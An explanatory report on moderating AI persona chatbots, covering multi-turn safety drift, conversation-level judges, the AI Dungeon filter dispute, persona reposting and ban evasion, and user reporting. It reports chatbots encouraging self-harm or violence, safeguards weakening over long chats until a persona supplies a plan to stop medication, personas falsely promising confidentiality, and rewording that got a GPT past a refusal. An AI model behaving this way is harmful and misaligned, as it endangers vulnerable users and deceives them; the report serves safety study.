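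One conversation per persona is too few to tell how often this happens. The user's messages also became more determined during the chat, from "maybe I should stop" to a direct request for a plan. Asking for the plan at the start of a new chat would have helped separate the effect of length from the effect of the request. Still, a person who wants to stop their medication may well keep pushing, so a safeguard that works only on the first attempt would do little to protect them.

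Hengesbach and Winters also quote an August 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. One reason is that as a conversation gets longer, it makes up more of what the model reads. If a therapist persona has spent 60 messages agreeing that the user's medication is the problem, a plan to stop taking it fits the earlier messages.

Drift does not always lead towards compliance. Chu and colleagues analysed data in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. Over that time, the model became more likely to set limits or refer distressed users elsewhere. It also asked fewer follow-up questions. When users described inner distress, the estimated probability of a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. A filter that checks one reply at a time would not detect this, because a reply without a question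 is not wrong in itself.

There is especially little evidence about role play in real chats. Chu and colleagues excluded role-play chats that were disconnected from the user's real identity, and they could not see how authors had set up the Character.AI personas. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) notes that large collections of companion chats are scarce because the chats are private.

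### Judging the whole conversation

A check on the whole conversation can connect messages a user sent an hour apart. For example, a user might tell a fitness coach persona that she is 15, give her weight 30 messages later, and eventually ask how much she should eat. The answer might be fine for a heavy adult but dangerous for her, and the checker needs all three messages to detect the danger.

Repeated advice can also do more harm than any single piece of it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes an eating-disorder support chatbot that went out of service after users reported that it repeatedly suggested they lose weight, restrict calories and weigh themselves often. The chatbot used fixed rules instead of a language model, so this kind of harm can occur without one.

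Rereading the whole conversation after each reply takes a lot of computation. In a conversation with 300 messages from each side, the checker would read about 90,000 messages in total, compared with 600 if it read each one once. Checking after every 20 replies would cut the total to 4,800, but a harmful turn could then continue for up to 19 more replies before the next check. The platform could also keep a running summary, but it might leave out a detail such as the user's age.

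Language models are still unreliable at spotting rule violations in a conversation. In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had models judge 318 simulated customer-service conversations, each with about four planted violations. For every turn, the model had to name the rule that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it.

GPT-5 correctly judged 92% of the turns that followed the rules and caught between 78% and 84% of the violations, depending on the industry. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result for whole conversations, judging every turn correctly in 57% of the healthcare conversations. Even an accurate judge can score low on this measure because errors add up over a conversation. A judge that is right about each turn 95% of the time would get 12 turns in a row right only 54% of the time.

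GPT-5 erred by being too strict with compliant turns and too lenient with violations. It invented requirements, such as exact wording, but accepted replies that resembled the required action without fulfilling it. However, in 57% of the errors on compliant turns, it chose the wrong rule, sometimes while correctly finding no violation, so not all of these errors would cause a wrong block. The missed violations probably overstate the problem too, because the researchers deliberately selected violations that another judge had missed.

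A small model trained for the task caught more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries. A persona platform could train its own judge similarly, but it would first need examples with reliable labels. Those are harder to get for fiction than for airline bookings, since annotators in the GPT Store study had low agreement about role play.

The logs from harmed users suggest how accurate such a judge might be on real conversations. Moore and colleagues had a model read each message along with the three before it, then checked every message it flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%). Separating role play from sincere statements took them many rounds of revision. A larger share of the flags would probably be wrong among ordinary users, because the people in this study were in serious difficulty, while many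 ordinary users are writing fiction.

### Stepping in

The gentlest response is a refusal within the story. Silas the safe-breaker, for example, can say that his memory isn't what it was and change the subject. The story continues, but the user may not realise that the platform objected, and can ask for another reply. If the model drops the role and speaks plainly, the user knows where the limit is, but an intimate or dramatic scene ends abruptly.

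eSafety's findings include several versions of this. Chai switches to a different model when its classifier flags a message, and that model tells the user that the message was inappropriate. Character.AI shows a pop-up when it filters a reply, and points users to support when a message matches its list of terms about suicide and self-harm. eSafety found that the other three services did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message, and Chub AI did not look for it. Chai is a confusing case, because it also told eSafety that its replacement model offered "resources and de-escalation".

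Pointing someone to help is sensible, but it can become a way of dismissing them. Moore and colleagues note that patients can benefit from talking about suicidal thoughts, and Chu and colleagues cite research in which replies that relied heavily on referrals reduced people's motivation to seek help. Ending the chat is therefore a poor default for someone in crisis. It is probably better to show a helpline and let the conversation continue without the persona, with tighter limits on what the model may say.

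Leaving the response to the model is risky. When users in Moore and colleagues' logs expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. For violent thoughts, the paper gives the share of encouraging or assisting replies as 17% in one place and 33% in another. Ending the chat makes more sense when a user keeps requesting forbidden material and shows no sign of distress.

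Earlier messages remain in the history that the model reads unless the platform removes them. After a refusal, 50 messages of build-up may therefore lead the model back to the same subject. The platform can remove the worst passages from what it sends to the model, but the character may then seem to have forgotten half of the story.

### AI Dungeon and private stories

The main objections to these checks are that they damage fiction and invade privacy. Players of AI Dungeon raised both in 2021. In the game, a player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched it in December 2019 using OpenAI's technology (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*).

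By early 2021, some players were producing sexual stories about children. An extract from Simonite's article in the AI Incident Database says that a new monitoring system revealed this and that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* says instead that the company learned players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI itself. Latitude says it then had to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which was too strict for a game with sex and fantasy violence. It feared that OpenAI would otherwise shut it down.

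Latitude introduced its filter in April 2021 without warning players. The filter reacted to the phrase "8-year-old laptop". One player told VICE that it had interrupted a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and stopped a mother in another story from hugging her children goodbye (*Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*). Players also posted examples that the filter should have caught but didn't. None of these accounts gives the filter's precision or recall, and people are more likely to post about a ridiculous error than a correct block.

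Staff review caused at least as much anger. Latitude said if a flag seemed correct, moderators might look through the user's other stories. One player who had been using the game to deal with childhood sexual abuse compared this to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, said people read stories only in "very few cases", to check the automated system and remove forbidden content. A security researcher had also just reported a flaw that exposed what players typed.

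Some players lost their accounts for text they had not written. Latitude had trained its model on data containing unsafe material, and it later found that OpenAI's base model contained some too. The model could therefore introduce forbidden content into an innocent story, and the automated system could ban the player for it. Unlike a forum moderator, who can safely assume that the owner of an account wrote its posts, a persona platform needs to check who introduced the harmful element before it punishes anyone.

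AI Dungeon's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, according to *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* in Utah Business. In August 2021, Latitude stopped reading players' stories. It also stopped blocking messages that triggered OpenAI's filter and began sending them to Latitude's own models instead, Techdirt reported. Latitude now automatically limits what the model may generate, mainly to prevent the sexual exploitation of children. It doesn't penalize players for reaching these limits in private play, and no person reviews what happened. Latitude rates and moderates only the stories that players publish.

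### Judging fiction by what a reader could use

The University of Chicago describes a study led by Lan Gao that examined more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in AI tools. Like AI Dungeon's players, fiction writers complained about filters, which blocked violence in their historical and fantasy stories. People also got different results for identical requests. Users generally thought the tools blocked obviously malicious material well. The researchers recommend warnings instead of blocks where possible.

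A platform can also check whether a reply would be useful for causing harm outside the story. Under this test, Silas can describe the night his torch ran out of gas, but he can't explain how to open a particular make of safe. Chai's message classifier takes a related approach and looks for the goal of the conversation. Chai told eSafety that it avoids sentiment analysis, which rates text as positive or negative, because it considers the method unsuitable for fiction.

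This works best for instructions. A working method for opening a safe is just as useful when a fictional burglar explains it, and a plan for stopping medication can hurt someone despite Character.AI's notice to treat everything as fiction. It works less well when the harm comes from the effect on the reader, as when a character urges a lonely user to die without giving any useful information. For encouragement of self-harm, the platform has to consider whether the user seems to be speaking about themselves. For sexual content about children, banning the theme is simpler and easier to defend.

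### Checking without reading

Automatic checks answer part of the privacy objection, since software can block a reply without any person seeing it. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi also told eSafety that they used private conversations to train or improve their models. It would be odd for a company to train on a user's messages but refuse, on privacy grounds, to check whether a reply encourages suicide.

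Users may not know how little privacy they have. All five personas that Hengesbach and Winters tested said the conversation was confidential, although Character.AI's terms allow the company to distribute and commercialise what users submit. A platform could treat such promises as harmful replies and block them. This would be easier than judging a love scene, because the promises are simply false.

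If no person reads the conversations, a platform has trouble learning how often its filter is wrong. It can measure errors on simulated conversations and on chats that users donate, but donors will probably hold back the most embarrassing ones. It can also let users report replies they think were wrongly blocked. Those reports would reveal some false alarms but few missed harms, because a user who wanted a harmful reply has no reason to report it.

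Human review is most justified when a mistake could get someone banned. Of the 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts in Moore and colleagues' logs, 51 were flagged wrongly, so a platform that banned users automatically would have acted on those errors. A reasonable rule is to let software block or replace a reply on its own, but to require a person to read the relevant passage before any ban. Some laws also require companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, so a platform can't promise that chats will always stay private.

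## What happens after a persona is removed or its author is banned?

Removals and bans usually reduce rule-breaking on the service that imposes them, according to studies of posts, accounts and forums. But some people return within days, and some communities rebuild on their own sites. There is much less evidence on personas, and nobody seems to have published a reoffending rate for persona authors or measured how often a removed persona comes back.

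An author breaking the rules again is a separate problem from a removed persona reappearing, because anyone can repost the persona. Its users can also move to a service with weaker rules, and the original platform may never notice.

### Deleting a comment

The clearest evidence that a removal changes later behaviour comes from Facebook. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million comments by 1.3 million American adults. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. It deleted those above a higher threshold and warned their writers. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so comparing what their writers did next comes close to a randomised experiment.

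First-time offenders on Facebook whose comments narrowly escaped deletion had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted over the next week. Deletion lowered that average by 0.12, or about half. It also made people comment less at first, but that effect faded within four weeks, while the drop in rule-breaking lasted. Deletion also reduced rule-breaking among people with a recent violation, whom Facebook suspended for a day as well. Hiding a comment had no clear effect.

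These results apply to borderline comments. People who post open threats, which would score far above the threshold, might react differently. The researchers could also count only what Facebook's systems caught, so someone who learned to disguise threats would appear to have stopped. The difference between deleting and hiding still matters for personas, because quietly dropping a persona from search results is closer to hiding it, and its author may learn nothing from that.

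Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in short threads, perhaps because they no longer had a hostile comment to answer. A private chat with a persona has no other participants, so the nearest equivalent is deleting a harmful reply from the chat history, which removes an example the model might follow.

### Closing a forum

In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, where people ridiculed photographs of overweight people, and also closed a forum devoted to racist abuse. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed 22,211 users of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 users of the racist forum. They matched each with a similar user of related forums that stayed open.

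After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of the matched users. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Those who stayed on Reddit cut their use of hateful words by at least 80%. Some users opened replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed these or they died out within weeks. Hate speech did not change significantly in the forums that many of the former users moved to.

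The 80% figure overstates how much people changed, because the total before the ban includes what they wrote in the banned forums. Suppose someone posted 90 insults in r/fatpeoplehate and 10 elsewhere. Closing the forum would cut their total by 90% even if they kept posting as before everywhere else.

In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) avoided this problem by counting only comments outside the banned forums. They studied June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums at once but did not suspend their users. They identified some 189,000 people who had commented in the 112 largest of these forums. These people used about 20% fewer slurs after the ban, and the drop remained when they were compared with others in the same discussions.

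The affected users were no more likely than anyone else to leave Reddit, and those who had spent the most time in the banned forums commented more in other forums. Affected users replied to each other more often for about a week and then returned to normal, so they do not seem to have rebuilt their communities on the site. However, a list of slurs misses disguised ones, and someone who took their worst posts to another website would also appear to have improved on Reddit.

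The 20% figure is the better estimate of how much closing a forum changes its members, while the 80% figure is closer to what Reddit gained, since the posts in the banned forums disappeared.

### Returning with a new account

A banned person can open another account. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, searched Wikipedia's records of people caught running several accounts. They found 8,551 people or organisations that opened a new account after a ban and then lost that one too. Half of them came back within about five days. The new account typically lasted three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the old one, though 32% of new accounts lasted longer than the old ones. Many came back repeatedly, for a total of 32,661 returns, an average of nearly four each.

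The study does not show what share of banned people return, because it includes only those who returned and got caught. It leaves out people who came back and behaved well, and people who escaped notice. The second group may be large, since Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit figure that moderators identify only 10% of the people who evade bans.

### Moving to another site

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities that built their own websites after Reddit acted against them. r/The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who believed they would always be lonely because of their looks. The totals below cover the 120 days before and after each move.

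| Community | Users on Reddit | Users on the new site | Posts on Reddit | Posts on the new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The researchers fitted trend lines to the daily figures and estimated that posting fell sharply at the move, by 55% of its earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. But the new Incels site had 15% more posts in total than r/Incels, written by an eighth as many users. The two results probably differ partly because r/Incels was growing quickly before its ban, so its average over those months was well below its final level.

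The move does not seem to have made individual members more active. Among users the researchers could trace by username, the most active 25% posted about a quarter as much as before. The new sites had more posts per user because the people who moved were already unusually active. Both communities also attracted fewer newcomers, which may be the most valuable effect.

The Trump supporters' community shrank after the ban, but the remaining members became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned their favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. The Incels showed no clear change in hostility.

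### What remains of a deleted persona

When a platform deletes a post, the harmful text is gone unless someone has copied it. Deleting a persona removes only the persona prompt, which is one of the inputs to a reply. The base model and the author's own copy of the prompt remain. On sites that share persona files, the copies other people have downloaded remain too.

Past chats can also serve as a rough copy of a removed persona. Someone who saved a long conversation could paste the greeting and a few replies into a new persona as sample dialogue, and the model would imitate them even without the original instructions. Regular users can therefore often rebuild something like the persona, whereas a reader who remembers a deleted post usually can't reproduce it.

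A persona's audience is harder to copy than the persona itself. Lee and Joseph found that 1.6% of the Character.AI personas they collected accounted for more than 80% of all interactions. A copy of a popular persona starts with no chats, likes or place in the listing. Deleting the original may therefore do a lot of good even if ten copies appear the next day, provided its users don't find them quickly.

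### The Warner Bros. deletions

In late 2024 Character.AI deleted large numbers of characters from *Harry Potter* and other series whose film rights Warner Bros. Discovery holds. One Severus Snape persona had 47.3 million chats before it disappeared, according to a screenshot described in Harrison Dupré's *Users Furious as Character.AI Deletes Countless Beloved “Harry Potter” Chatbots*. The company cited copyright law but did not say whether Warner Bros. had complained, Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They’re Not Coming Back*.

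The deletions were inconsistent. Most personas named "Severus Snape" disappeared, while "Husband Snape" and "Dad Snape" stayed. Most named "Ronald Weasley" also disappeared, but most named "Ron Weasley" stayed. Software that matches exact names would produce roughly this pattern. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* mentions a surviving "Harold Putter" and "Dany Dragonlady", and some users referred to Harry Potter as "the boy who lived".

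It is hard to tell how many of these personas were replacements and how many were originals that the company had missed. The articles appeared within days of the deletions, and nobody seems to have counted since. But SaskToday quotes one fan who was devastated to lose their favourite characters and had decided to create their own.

Famous characters are especially easy to rebuild because the base model's training data describes them. A new author can write "the boy who lived" and rely on the model for the rest. An invented character with a 20-page hidden backstory is much harder to restore, unless someone kept the file. Deleting prompts may therefore be least effective against the personas that rights holders most want removed.

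Character.AI took down the characters Disney objected to after receiving a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025, according to No Film School's *Disney Sends Character.AI a Cease and Desist*. Character.AI also wants rights holders to offer "controlled" versions of their characters on its service, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports, so some deleted characters could return with permission. That would make sense for copyright, where the objection is to who published the character, but not for a persona that encourages self-harm.

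### How often is a removed persona available?

Suppose a harmful persona stays up for an average of T days before the platform removes it, and a copy appears an average of R days later. If this keeps happening, the share of time during which some version is available is

A = T / (T + R)

If removal takes 14 days and a copy appears two days later, the persona is available for 14 days out of every 16, or 87.5% of the time. The platform can reduce this share by removing copies faster or by making them harder to publish.

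| Days until removal | Days until a copy appears | Share of time available |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 87.5% |
| 14 | 5 | 74% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 14 | 60 | 19% |

The five-day row is close to the typical gap on Wikipedia, but that gap covers only people who came back. Availability falls to zero if nobody reposts the persona, and is higher than the table shows if several people do. With three independent copies, each available a third of the time, a user could find at least one 70% of the time.

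Faster removal can also reduce use by more than it reduces availability. Say a new copy gets 100 chats on its first day, 200 on its second and so on, as more people discover it. If the platform removes it after 14 days, it gets 10,500 chats, or 656 a day over the 16-day cycle. If the platform removes it after one day, it gets only 100, or 33 a day over a three-day cycle. Availability falls by 62%, from 87.5% to 33%, while chats per day fall by 95%.

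That calculation assumes that each copy has to find a new audience. If the persona's regular users share a link to every new copy in a Discord group, they arrive on the first day, and faster removal prevents much less. A platform could tell which situation it faces by checking whether the same accounts keep using the new copies.

### Recognising a copy

Platforms already have a good way to catch banned images that people upload again. Software reduces each banned image to a short fingerprint and compares the fingerprint of every new upload with the stored ones. Resizing the image changes its fingerprint only slightly, so the software can still recognise it without a person having to judge it again.

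The same method works for a persona's picture and for a prompt that someone pastes back unchanged. It works badly for a reworded prompt. Consider three instructions for Silas, the retired safe-breaker:

1. Silas always explains how to open a real safe.
2. Silas never explains how to open a real safe.
3. The old burglar teaches visitors to crack actual safes.

The Jaccard index, a common measure of similarity, is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The "always" and "never" versions share eight words out of ten, for a score of 0.80. The "always" version and the burglar version share only the word "to", out of 17, for a score of 0.06. The "never" version therefore scores much higher than the burglar version, even though it is a safety instruction and the burglar version is the true copy.

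Language models can compare meanings instead of words, which should help with paraphrases. Niverthi and colleagues compared Wikipedia accounts both ways. Word overlap averaged 0.118 between a ban evader's old and new accounts, and 0.046 between unrelated bad accounts. Similarity of meaning averaged 0.911 for the evader's accounts and 0.832 for the unrelated ones. These differences are real but small, so a platform that relied on either measure alone would probably make many mistakes.

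Combining such clues with timing and the pages people edited worked much better. When the software ranked the banned accounts that might belong to a known evader, the right one nearly always came first. But the task was easier because someone had already established that the new account belonged to an evader. Personas may also contain fewer clues, since many are short.

A persona reposted word for word may behave quite differently from the original if the platform has since changed its model, so even a perfect text match doesn't show that the new persona will break the rules. Illegal images don't raise this problem, because a reposted copy is just as illegal as the original. A sensible platform would use text matching to decide which new personas to test, then ask them the questions that the deleted persona failed.

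A matcher's false alarm rate matters because users create so many personas. Character.AI told Fortune (2025) that its users created hundreds of thousands of characters every day. At 200,000 a day, a matcher that wrongly flagged 0.1% would produce 200 false alarms daily. Testing each of those with 50 questions would take 10,000 replies, which is manageable. If the matcher wrongly flagged 5%, the same testing would take 500,000 replies.

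### Who is the repeat offender?

An author may write a mild persona that a user then steers towards harm while chatting. Suppose the persona Silas has had 10,000 conversations and gave a working method for opening a safe in 30 of them.

Perhaps 25 of the 30 belong to three users who kept rewording the request after Silas refused. Punishing the author would then achieve little, because those three could try another fictional burglar. Or perhaps 30 different people each asked one casual question and got a method straight away. In that case the users did little wrong, and the problem is how the model plays Silas. The persona's prompt is the same in both cases, so the platform has to look at the conversations to tell which one happened.

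A strike system bans an account after a set number of violations. For personas, it should count only violations that a person chose to commit and exclude harmful replies that nobody asked for.

| What happened | Who gets a strike | What else the platform should do |
|---|---|---|
| The author wrote forbidden instructions | Author | Remove the persona |
| The author reposted a persona after learning why it was removed | Author | Block the copy |
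| A user kept pushing for forbidden material after refusals | Chatting user | Usually leave the persona up |
| A mild prompt and an ordinary question led to a harmful reply | Nobody | Restrict the persona or fix the model |

When it is unclear whether the persona, the user's messages or the model caused a harmful reply, the platform can send the user's messages to a bland persona and send ordinary messages to the original one. If the bland persona also gives harmful replies, the user's messages or the model are the more likely cause. This test would have helped the AI Dungeon players who lost their accounts over text that the model had introduced.

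Strike rules also need to account for how much someone publishes. Lee and Joseph report that the ten most-followed Character.AI users had each made between 100 and 700 characters. If every harmless persona has a 1% chance of wrongful removal, an author with two harmless personas has a 2% chance of at least one undeserved strike, while an author with 300 has a 95% chance. A fixed limit of three strikes would eventually ban many of the most prolific authors, even if they were as careful as everyone else.

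Suspending an author also has less effect than suspending a Facebook commenter, because the author's personas can keep talking unless the platform removes them too. The characters made by each of those ten users had between 216 million and almost a billion chats in total, so deleting all of one author's characters over one bad persona would upset many people who had done nothing wrong. It would be fairer to stop the author from publishing new personas while moderators check the existing ones.

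A platform could measure reoffending by using the design of the Facebook study. It would compare authors whose personas scored just above the removal threshold with those whose personas scored just below it, and count violations over the next three months, including any on new accounts. Outsiders can't do this well because they usually don't know why a persona has vanished and can't tell which accounts belong to the same person.

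### Character.AI's ban on under-18s

Character.AI's largest known ban applied to users who chat with personas and did not remove any personas. The company had already tried a narrower restriction in early 2025. In *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*, Harrison Dupré found that test accounts registered as 14, 16 and 17 years old could no longer open characters based on celebrities or from *Twilight* or *The Hunger Games*, while an adult account still could.

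On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit further before the full ban on 25 November, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It also introduced a new age-checking system and promised teenagers other things to do with characters, such as making videos and stories. The company cited questions from regulators, and it was also facing several lawsuits.

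Teenagers filled Reddit threads with pleas for alternatives to Character.AI, and small developers went there to recruit them, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Dennis Colley, who launched an app called HereHaven in January 2026, said of the people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages for promoting it.

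These services are small. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users when the Bureau spoke to Campo. OpenCharacter's founder said it had 100,000 users and that they came from Character.AI communities, but it is unclear how many arrived after the ban. Nobody has measured how many teenagers switched to another app, lied about their age or stopped. The Bureau looked for developers who courted these users, so its examples can't show what a typical teenager did.

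Even a small share of banned users moving to other services could offset much of the ban's benefit if those services are much less safe. Let m be the share of banned users who move, and k the harm rate on the new service divided by the rate on the old one. If those users chat as much as before, the remaining harm is m × k times the original amount, so the ban reduces total harm only if m × k is below 1.

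Liao and colleagues found an 11-fold gap between the best and worst models. If k were 11, the ban would stop reducing harm once about 9% of the banned teenagers had moved. The real ratio is unknown, and Character.AI's models may be far from the best. But a large difference is plausible, because OpenCharacter let users connect models with their safeguards removed.

The small services also have fewer moderators. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app called AICHIKI with his wife, said the two of them read the flagged chats themselves. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. Seewa AI promised users their conversations were encrypted, but Campo could read all of them.

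Former members of r/The_Donald needed a new website with enough people on it to argue with, but a teenager who misses a persona needs only its text and a model that will play it. Cristina López G, who co-wrote Graphika's report on harmful personas, told the Bureau that some users now teach each other to build chatbots without any safeguards. Users who run these chatbots on their own computers don't depend on a platform that could ban them.

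## Can users and communities moderate personas?

Communities can moderate a persona's public content, such as its description, tags and comments, much as they moderate posts. They can do far less about its conversations, because usually only one person sees each one. If a reply is harmful, that person may have wanted it or may be the one it hurts.

On a forum, many people read the same post. Members who object can report it, vote it down or argue with its writer, and newcomers who see this happen learn what the forum tolerates. Volunteer moderators deal with the reports.

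### Posting the rules

The best evidence that newcomers learn a forum's norms comes from a randomised experiment on r/science, a Reddit forum with 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes the experiment, which covered 2,190 discussions over 29 days. Software put a message at the top of some discussions and left it off others. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice. To keep the message from affecting their decisions, the moderators changed the forum's code so that they could not tell which discussions had it.

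Without the message, 52.5% of newcomers' comments followed the rules. With it, that share was about 8 percentage points higher, but newcomers also wrote 70% more comments, so moderators probably had more to remove. For example, if a set of discussions would normally attract 100 newcomer comments, moderators would remove about 47 of them. With the message, newcomers would write about 170 comments, and moderators would remove about 67.

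Matias could not tell whether the message changed people's behaviour or attracted people who were more careful. He also counted every removed comment, including harmless jokes, so the experiment does not show how much harassment the message prevented.

Reminders about good behaviour do not always work. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of seven messages, or none, as they entered a simulated social media feed. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Perhaps the r/science message worked better because it came from moderators who really would delete offending comments.

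A persona platform could repeat the r/science experiment on its character creation page by showing the rules to a random half of new authors and comparing how many personas moderators later remove from each half. A similar message in a private chat seems less promising, because norms are beliefs about what other people accept, and no one else is in the chat.

### Shared account blocklists

Users can also protect each other without the platform's help. On Twitter, volunteers made shared blocklists that let subscribers block thousands of accounts at once. For *Online Harassment and Content Moderation* (2018), Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues interviewed 14 people who subscribed to such lists and 14 who were on one of them, the Good Game Auto Blocker. This list contained 9,823 accounts and targeted supporters of GamerGate, an online movement that many Twitter users blamed for harassment campaigns.

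At least in its early days, software compiled most of the Auto Blocker's list. It started with a few prominent GamerGate accounts and added anyone who followed more than two of them. One subscriber said this put the fast-food chain KFC on the list, because its account followed back anyone who followed it. Another list, Block Bot, added an account only if two volunteer moderators agreed. Many interviewees complained that the Auto Blocker blocked accounts by mistake, but none said this about Block Bot.

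Many subscribers said they received much less abuse. A Block Bot moderator said people had told her they could not be online without the bot. Subscribers did not seem bothered by mistaken blocks, and they could reverse any they noticed.

The list's mistakes harmed the people on it. All 14 thought that blocklists blocked people unfairly. One said the list's managers refused to remove her because of people she had retweeted. Another, a game designer, discovered that an association for his profession had promoted the list as a way to block the worst harassers. People who started new lists often copied old ones, so a single mistake could cut someone off from many groups, a problem that Jhaver and colleagues call "blocking contagion".

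We cannot tell from these interviews how many of the 9,823 accounts deserved to be there, because the researchers did not judge whether anyone had harassed others, and only about one in five of the people they contacted agreed to talk.

A shared blocklist of persona authors could help people keep certain characters out of their search results. But blocklists protect people from unwanted contact, and users mostly choose which personas to open. Someone looking for an anorexia coach would not subscribe to a list that hides such personas, and could use a public list as a directory to find them. Wrongly listing an author could also do more damage than on Twitter, since the most popular persona authors have hundreds of characters each.

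### How accurate are user reports?

On the Polish site Wykop.pl, 49% of the content that users reported was within the rules, according to *BAN-PL* (2023). Users sent in 30,000 to 60,000 reports a month, and five of the site's 14 moderators assessed each one separately. Even at the lower figure, each moderator made an average of more than 10,000 assessments a month.

Yahoo Answers, a site where people answered each other's questions, seems to have had more reliable reporters. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) studied 10 million reports. The number of reports a user made correlated strongly with the number that Yahoo's inspectors upheld, at 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers conclude that people rarely misused the reporting button. However, a correlation cannot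 show what share of reports were right, because it would be 1 even if the inspectors had upheld exactly half of every user's reports.

Reports on Yahoo Answers were fast but incomplete. When users reported a bad post, they did so within ten minutes half the time. About 40% of the people whose accounts Yahoo suspended had never been reported.

*Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) notes that disgruntled users can also abuse reporting by working together to overwhelm moderators or target people they disagree with. People who report in good faith often struggle to understand the form's categories, according to *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023).

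### A chat with one person in it

Yahoo's users could report a bad answer within minutes because strangers were reading it. In a private chat with a persona, a user who asked for a harmful reply has no reason to report it. A user who is being harmed may not recognise it, or may be too attached to the character to complain.

*User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) shows how strong that attachment can be. The researchers interviewed 20 regular users of companion apps who had complained publicly about sexist, racist or otherwise discriminatory replies. Many tried to correct the character's behaviour themselves. Eleven reasoned with it, as if teaching a child, and six asked for a new reply or rewrote the old one. Some rewound the chat to erase the offending part, but one woman compared this to making a boyfriend forget months of memories over one remark. Nine gave the reply a low rating or clicked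 "dislike".

Correcting a companion in these chats usually helped only the user who did it, whereas a public correction on a forum also teaches the people who read it. One user said that long, gentle conversations had made a companion less likely to say discriminatory things, but that it would say them again to a new account. That user and one other had also argued with companions for hours without changing them, and found it very distressing.

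Ratings can affect other users if the platform trains on them. One interviewee hoped that "good users" would improve a companion for everyone. But if most of a cruel character's regular users enjoy the cruelty, they will give it five stars. Popularity is a poor guide to safety for the same reason. On half of the platforms that Wei and colleagues tested, popular characters were significantly less safe than random ones.

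The author often cannot correct the persona either, because they may not see its conversations with users. GPT creators, for example, cannot see them. A platform could forward a report to the author if the reporter agrees.

### What a useful report contains

A moderator can check a report about a post by reading the post, but may open a reported persona, ask it the same question and get a harmless answer. Rodriguez and colleagues tested a cybersecurity GPT that gave technical help with monitoring tools for network administration. It refused when the request said that the people being monitored had not consented, but helped again when the researchers left out that detail. A moderator would need the exact wording of the request to check a report that said only "this GPT helps people spy on others".

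Even with the exact wording of a conversation, a moderator may not be able to reproduce a harmful reply. Suppose a persona gives one 5% of the time at a certain point in a conversation. A moderator who replays that point ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.95¹⁰), and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The platform should therefore keep the original reply as evidence and use replays to estimate how often the problem occurs.

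A useful report would include the following:

| Item | Why the moderator needs it |
|---|---|
| The conversation up to the reply | Earlier messages influence what the model writes |
| The original reply, any edits and any rejected versions | The user may have changed the reply or asked for 30 others first |
| The version of the persona prompt | The author may have edited it since |
| The model version, settings and platform instructions | Another model may answer differently |
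| The user's reason for reporting | The harm may depend on something the moderator can't see, such as the user's age |

The platform's software could attach everything except the reason. Most people would send a screenshot, which usually shows a few messages and none of the technical details.

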